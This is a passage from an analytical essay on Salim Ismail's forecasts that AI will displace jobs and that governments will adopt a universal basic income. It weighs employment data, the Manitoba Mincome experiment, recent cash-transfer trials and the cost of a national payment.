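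Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is more reassuring. The Carnegie Endowment places him among "the patient" in its survey of the jobs debate. He and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because organizations are slow to change how they work. Like Ismail, they expect many people to move into controlling AI systems, but Ismail expects change to come sooner. He gives software, marketing and consulting months to change, manufacturing one to three years, and regulated industries three to seven. Yet he also writes in his draft that factories took about forty years to reorganize around electric motors. Over forty years, most workers can finish their careers while younger people train for something else, so the historical record is much more comforting if Narayanan is right about the pace.

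### What has happened to jobs so far

AI has had little visible effect on employment in the workforce as a whole. Fortune (2026) reports an update to research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, who use records from the payroll company ADP to compare occupations by how much of their work AI can do. In the year to April 2026, employment fell 0.2 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew 0.1 per cent in the least exposed. Economists at Anthropic have also found no significant effect on the US labour market, although the company's chief executive is among those warning of one.

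Workers' own reports are similar. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6 per cent said they had taken a job that didn't exist before AI, such as labelling data. This supports Ismail's view that new work appears alongside the losses. But 3 per cent of the sample is fewer than 40 people, and workers may not know why they lost a job. The question also doesn't count people whom employers never hired.

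Those people are probably young. In the Stanford data, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations is shrinking by 3.8 per cent a year. Unemployment among new graduates was 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to a brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. Beginners often do the routine research and writing that AI now does well. Ismail warns in his draft that automating entry-level accounting removes the work through which future controllers learn judgment.

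AI may not be the main cause of the decline in exposed occupations. Brookings cites research that found job advertisements in these occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, as interest rates were rising. Hale (2026), in *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, describes a report that reached a similar conclusion about graduate unemployment. But interest rates explain the start of the decline better than its later part. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell by 2.8 per cent in the year to April 2024 and by more than 4 per cent a year after that, when American rates had already stopped rising. AI is probably responsible for some of the later fall.

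Ismail uses customer service to show how people will move up, but his main example, the payments company Klarna, is mixed. His slides present Klarna as a success, with AI replacing 700 full-time workers. They omit that the company began hiring human agents again in 2025, after its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service.

His forecast also depends on new companies, about which there is less evidence. Americans filed about 5.2 million applications to start businesses in 2024, up from 3.5 million in 2019. Most of that increase came in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and most applicants never hire anyone.

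## The dangerous decade and the case for a basic income

Even if new companies eventually replace the jobs that AI takes, people will need an income in the meantime. Ismail expects about ten dangerous years, and he thinks governments will end up paying everyone a basic income. He admits he doesn't know how they will make that transition.

### Ten messy years

In the interview that Info-Tech published on 6 April 2026, Geoff Nielson credited the phrase "messy decade" to Mo Gawdat and asked whether Ismail agreed. Ismail did, and called the next ten years or so a "very, very big danger point". He said progress will "go vertical" afterwards if people handle those years well, but that the world could face several hundred years of Dark Ages if they don't.

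Ismail worries more about institutions than about machines. He counts about fifty institutions that people use to run the world, including legal systems, health care, intellectual property and government, and says technology is dissolving all of them. He explains this most clearly for democracy, where he argues that voters need time to agree but technology changes too fast for that, so they turn to strongmen who can decide quickly. The country then depends on one person's whims. He named Jair Bolsonaro and Donald Trump as examples. Brazil is an awkward case for him because its old institutions, though slow, worked. Voters removed Bolsonaro in 2022, and the Supreme Court convicted him in 2025 of plotting a coup.

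Ismail used to think the world would get either a "Star Trek" future of shared plenty or a "Mad Max" future of violence and collapse. He now thinks both are arriving together, the first in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen and the second in Gaza and Ukraine. He hopes abundant energy will sharply reduce war within two to four years, since he thinks countries fight over oil, but neither of the wars he named is mainly about oil.

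He was already forecasting a bad transition a decade ago. In *Massive disruption*, an undated interview with The Buzz Business, he was pessimistic about the short term but expected abundance and "a massive distribution of wealth" in 15 or 20 years. The interview probably dates from 2016, because he mentioned that Argentina's new president was a Singularity University alumnus, which points to Mauricio Macri, who took office in December 2015. That would put the predicted abundance between 2031 and 2036. His current forecast of ten more years from 2026 also ends in 2036, so the earlier forecast has not failed yet, but he has moved to the last date it allowed.

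His shorter-term forecasts from the same interview have done badly. He expected researchers to "deal with" cancer within five to seven years and Alzheimer's disease within seven to nine, and retail banking to disappear in about ten. All three deadlines have passed or are passing now. He also expected solar power to be able to meet all the world's energy needs in 16 years, around 2032. In 2024 it supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity, and electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use.

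### Trying new policies at the edge

Ismail advises governments, as he does companies, to build the new system at the edge of the old one and gradually move things across. He told Info-Tech that Dubai does this with its free zones, where media firms, for example, can work without the usual regulations. Officials can then extend whatever succeeds to the rest of the country. He also said that approval for a wind turbine in Colorado used to take two years, until an applicant put the power lines and other obstacles on a digital map. The system could then check a site in 30 seconds. Both are good examples of improving a rule or a procedure.

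He expects city-states to replace nation states in the longer run. He asked why Montreal would need Quebec, or even Canada, if it had solar energy, vertical farms and satellite internet. But Montreal gets most of its electricity from dams hundreds of kilometres away that belong to a provincially owned company. He also cited the pandemic, saying that all the small countries did well and all the big ones failed. In fact Bulgaria and North Macedonia had some of the world's highest death rates, while Japan, with about 125 million people, had one of the lowest among rich countries.

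Ismail said that "we're huge fans" of a universal basic income (UBI) and that government will move to it. But he has "very little confidence" that the public sector can make "such a big leap" from a system built on taxes, employment and unions. He thinks governments will have to do it anyway, because the present system is becoming too hard to run. He had made the same complaint a month earlier in *Andrew Yang* (2026), a 7 March episode of Moonshots with Peter Diamandis featuring the former US presidential candidate who campaigned for a UBI. Ismail asked Yang how to make the leap and added, "I'm waiting for enlightenment."

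Instead of a basic income, governments could extend unemployment benefits, subsidize wages or hire people for public works. Ismail's co-hosts raised the last two in the same conversation.

A city-sized trial could show whether payments arrive on time and what people do with them, but not how to fund a national UBI. A city of 100,000 people would need $1 billion a year to pay each of them $10,000. If a donor or the national government supplies the money, the trial doesn't test the tax. If the city taxes its own residents, high earners and companies can move to the next town while people who would gain move in. Countries have this problem too, but emigrating is much harder than moving to the next town. Free zones are an especially bad place to test the tax because they attract businesses with low taxes. Ismail favours both a UBI and a world of competing city-states, but that competition would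 make a generous UBI harder to fund.

Alaska is a partial exception. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from an investment fund built on oil revenue, and in 2025 each received $1,000. A small place can pay everyone something if it owns a valuable asset that can't be moved. Most cities have no oil, but they could tax land.

### Cash, high income or free services

The guests and hosts on *Moonshots* discussed several different policies, and it is easy to credit Ismail with ideas that belong to the others.

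| Proposal | Who put it forward | What people would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income (UBI) | Yang, with Ismail's support | Cash, perhaps $2,000 a month (Yang), or enough "to survive but not be happy" (Ismail) |
| Universal high income (UHI) | Elon Musk, in a recorded clip | Enough for a high standard of living |
| Universal basic services | Alexander Wissner-Gross | Energy, housing and health care free or nearly free |
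| Universal basic equity | Wissner-Gross | Dividends from a public investment fund |

Musk's version is the most generous and the least developed. Fortune (2026) noted early in the year that he had said little about how it would work. In an April post quoted in CounterPunch's *The Abundance Paradigm* (2026), he said the federal government should send the cheques. When Diamandis asked him how to reach universal high income instead of social unrest, Musk predicted both. Yang replied that a UBI would probably be needed as an intermediate step, and Ismail said he was "absolutely right".

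Ismail calls a UBI a "stability protocol", not a moral prize, meant to stop the economy collapsing when people lose the wages they would have spent. He would pay everyone and recover the money from richer people through taxes, which avoids checking who is poor enough to qualify. He wants to keep the payment low so that people still have a reason to work. That makes sense if they can find work that pays, but if AI has pushed down the pay for whatever they can do, they will be stuck at the level he describes as surviving but not happy.

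Wissner-Gross preferred to make essentials abundant and suggested a bundle of everything a person needs for $100 a month. Diamandis mentioned a prize for supplying food, housing, water, energy and internet access for $250. Yang liked the idea but thought cash would be faster, since the government can send money almost at once, while new housing needs permits and wealthy neighbours often oppose it. Ismail similarly said that the channels for delivering free services don't exist yet. Diamandis suggested using cash for the next one to three years and then bringing in services, which is a sensible order if the services do become cheap.

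Another co-host, Dave Blundin, argued that people quickly lose their motivation when they are paid not to work, and wanted to subsidize wages instead. Ismail objected that Canada's wage subsidies come with so many rules that applying for them is hardly worth the trouble.

### What happened in Manitoba

Ismail supported his case with a mostly inaccurate account of a 1970s program in the Canadian province of Manitoba. He said the province had introduced a UBI that was "staggeringly successful", and that after two years officials realized people hardly needed government any more and instantly cancelled it.

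The experiment, called Mincome, only topped up low incomes, so it was not a UBI. In the small town of Dauphin, a family of four received $4,800 a year minus 50 cents for every dollar it earned, according to Tomchuk's *Manitoba’s Mincome experiment* (2022). A family earning $2,000 therefore received $3,800 and had $5,800 in total, and one earning $9,600 received nothing. The payments in Dauphin lasted three years, from 1975 to 1977, according to Calnitsky and Latner (2014).

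When Mincome ended, nobody knew whether it had succeeded. Mason (2017), writing as custodian of the data in *Clarifying the impacts of the Mincome experiment*, says that collecting the data cost much more than planned, that researchers had completed no analysis by 1978, and that the federal and provincial governments jointly decided to stop. Only about 40 per cent of eligible people in Dauphin had joined. Tomchuk says that new governments cancelled the programme as too expensive after elections in 1979. That can't be the full explanation, because a Winnipeg newspaper reported the cancellation in January 1979, months before the federal Liberals lost power. In both accounts the problem was money, not a fear that government had become unnecessary.

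The later results were encouraging but modest. Mason reports that men who headed households worked only slightly less, while women cut back more. Tomchuk adds that new mothers stayed at home longer and teenage boys stayed at school.

Ontario would have been a better example of a government cancelling an experiment. A new Conservative government ended the province's three-year pilot in 2018, before it could produce full results. PBS NewsHour's *Ontario is canceling its basic income experiment* reports that a party spokesperson had earlier promised to continue the pilot.

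### What recent cash trials have found

Researchers now have much more evidence than Mincome provided. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Thirty of them chose at random who received the payments and published employment results. On average, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points, which is close to no effect.

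One of the largest trials found that people worked less. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 who received $50 a month. In the July 2024 version of the paper, which the researchers have since revised, the first group's other income fell by about $1,500 a year relative to the comparison group. That was about 13 cents for each dollar of the additional $11,400 a year they received, which left them $9,900 better off. The share working or looking for work fell by 2 percentage points, according to The Editors' *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?*. These results make Blundin's fear that motivation would vanish look exaggerated.

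The benefits were also smaller than supporters hoped. The same trial found no improvement in physical health, and the gains in mental health disappeared by the second year. The Argument's *Giving people money helped less than I thought it would* describes a similar pattern across several large randomized studies. Ismail said on *Moonshots* that "entrepreneurship explodes" under a basic income, but Landry (2024), reviewing pilots of nine to 36 months, found little evidence that the cash led people to create valuable new businesses. This matters because his jobs forecast depends on a great many new companies.

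Campaigners see the evidence differently. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment, based partly on frequent rises in full-time work among recipients. It mixes randomized trials with weaker studies and recipients' own accounts. Many pilots began during the pandemic, when many people were out of work and would have found jobs later anyway, so a rise among recipients is weak evidence without a comparison group. The group's *Right on Time* (2026) makes a more persuasive case that cash helps most when people's lives are changing, such as when they have a baby or fall seriously ill. Losing a job to AI would be another such change, although a payment only for people who have just lost a job would be cheaper than a UBI.

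None of these trials can show what a permanent national payment would do. People may keep a job because they know the money will stop in three years, or they may take time off now because they know they can't afford to later, so it isn't clear which way the short period biases the results. The charity GiveDirectly is running a trial in Kenya with payments for twelve years, but in villages far poorer than any American town. A few hundred recipients also can't push up a city's rents, whereas a payment to everyone might. The recipients didn't have to pay higher taxes to fund the payments, and they received the money when most people who wanted a job could still find one, which may not be true in the future that worries Ismail.

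### What a national payment would cost

The gross cost is the payment multiplied by the number of people. The table uses a population of about 340 million and a US economy of about $31 trillion, its size in 2025.

| Payment | Recipients | Cost per year | Share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 a month | 340 million | $1.0 trillion | 3% |
| $10,000 a year | 340 million | $3.4 trillion | 11% |
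| $1,000 a month (Yang's 2020 figure) | 340 million | $4.1 trillion | 13% |
| $2,000 a month (Yang in 2026) | 340 million | $8.2 trillion | 26% |
| $50,000 a year (Diamandis) | 200 million | $10 trillion | 32% |

Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* puts the cost of a basic income of $10,000 a year at three-quarters of the federal budget. The government spent about $7 trillion in 2025, so the cost is now closer to half the budget, but it is still about two-thirds of federal revenue.

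The net cost is lower, because many people would pay for their own cheques through taxes. Americans' personal income is about $26 trillion a year, and an extra flat tax of 13 per cent on all of it would cover $10,000 for everyone. Someone earning $30,000 would pay $3,900 and be $6,100 better off, while someone earning $200,000 would pay $26,000 and be $16,000 worse off. People earning about $77,000 would break even. In practice the rate would have to be higher, since much of that income is hard to tax. The economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted in Quartz, objects to collecting money from people only to send it back to them. That is wasteful if higher taxes discourage work, though checking everyone's income instead has costs too.

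Ismail hopes to save money elsewhere. He said on *Moonshots* that a well-designed UBI would let governments leave many services to the market. Acemoglu calls replacing all other welfare with a UBI a "terrible idea", because people with severe health conditions could lose their care. Acemoglu is right about this, at least at today's prices. Even average American health spending is over $10,000 a year, and a sick person's care can cost many times that, so the cash would not replace it.

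A payment of $250 a month looks affordable at $1 trillion, but it would cover a person's needs only if prices fell by about 90%, which is very unlikely to happen soon. Until then, a UBI that people could live on would cost several times as much.

Yang doubts that Congress will act in time and expects rich people to fund a basic income first, perhaps with $100 million or $500 million for one area. At $1,000 a month, $500 million would pay about 42,000 people for a year, which would make a good trial. But the roughly $7 trillion that America's billionaires held in 2025 would fund $10,000 a year for everyone for only two years, even if they could sell everything at full price.

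### Who gets the gains

For most families, the danger of the transition depends on whether prices fall before wages do. Suppose someone takes home $4,000 a month and spends $1,500 on a mortgage and $2,500 on everything else. If her pay falls by a quarter and her mortgage payment stays the same, she has $1,500 left, so everything else has to become 40 per cent cheaper before she can live as she did. A UBI of $10,000 a year, or $833 a month, would make up most of the lost pay, but it wouldn't cover the mortgage if she lost her job.

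We have good reason to fear that wages will fall first. Martin Ford, who wrote *Rise of the Robots*, told Quartz that AI may be able to replace office workers before it can greatly increase economic growth. The government would then need to pay for a UBI before the new wealth existed. Diamandis expects prices to rise quickly at first, as the government prints money to pay for a UBI, and to fall only once AI and robots increase supply. In that case the payment would lose value just when people needed it most. Wissner-Gross proposed printing money when a listener asked how people would repay debts once prices collapse. Inflation would reduce the real value of the mortgage in the example, but also of any savings people had put aside for a bad year.

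Employee pay and benefits fell from about 58 per cent of US gross domestic income around 1970 to a little over half by the mid-2020s. The decline began decades before modern AI, so it does not prove that AI is taking workers' income. Each percentage point is worth more than $300 billion a year, so a further fall of 11 points would shift about as much income from workers to owners as a $10,000 UBI would cost.

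A shift of income from wages to profits would also weaken the tax system that has to pay for the UBI. The federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes, and less than a tenth from taxes on company profits. After such a shift, it would have to tax profits and wealth more heavily or own some of the companies itself. Yang opposes an annual wealth tax because he thinks billionaires would leave the country.

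Ismail said on *Moonshots* that AI will make poverty worse if it raises productivity while concentrating ownership. He hopes AI will make things like education and health care cheap before concentrated ownership becomes a problem. Vinod Khosla puts more weight on politics. When Musk predicted that money would not matter by 2036, Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). Khosla's position is stronger because free zones and philanthropists can test a basic income, but only a national government can raise trillions of dollars a year to fund one.

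Public ownership would need the same political will. To pay every American $10,000 a year from a 4 per cent return, Wissner-Gross's investment fund would have to hold $85 trillion, more than the US stock market was worth at the end of 2025. Norway could do something similar with its oil fund, which holds about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian. A 3 per cent return on that would pay each of them over $10,000 a year. Norway spends the money on its public budget instead. It has the fund only because its parliament voted in 1990, before the large surpluses arrived, to save the oil revenue.
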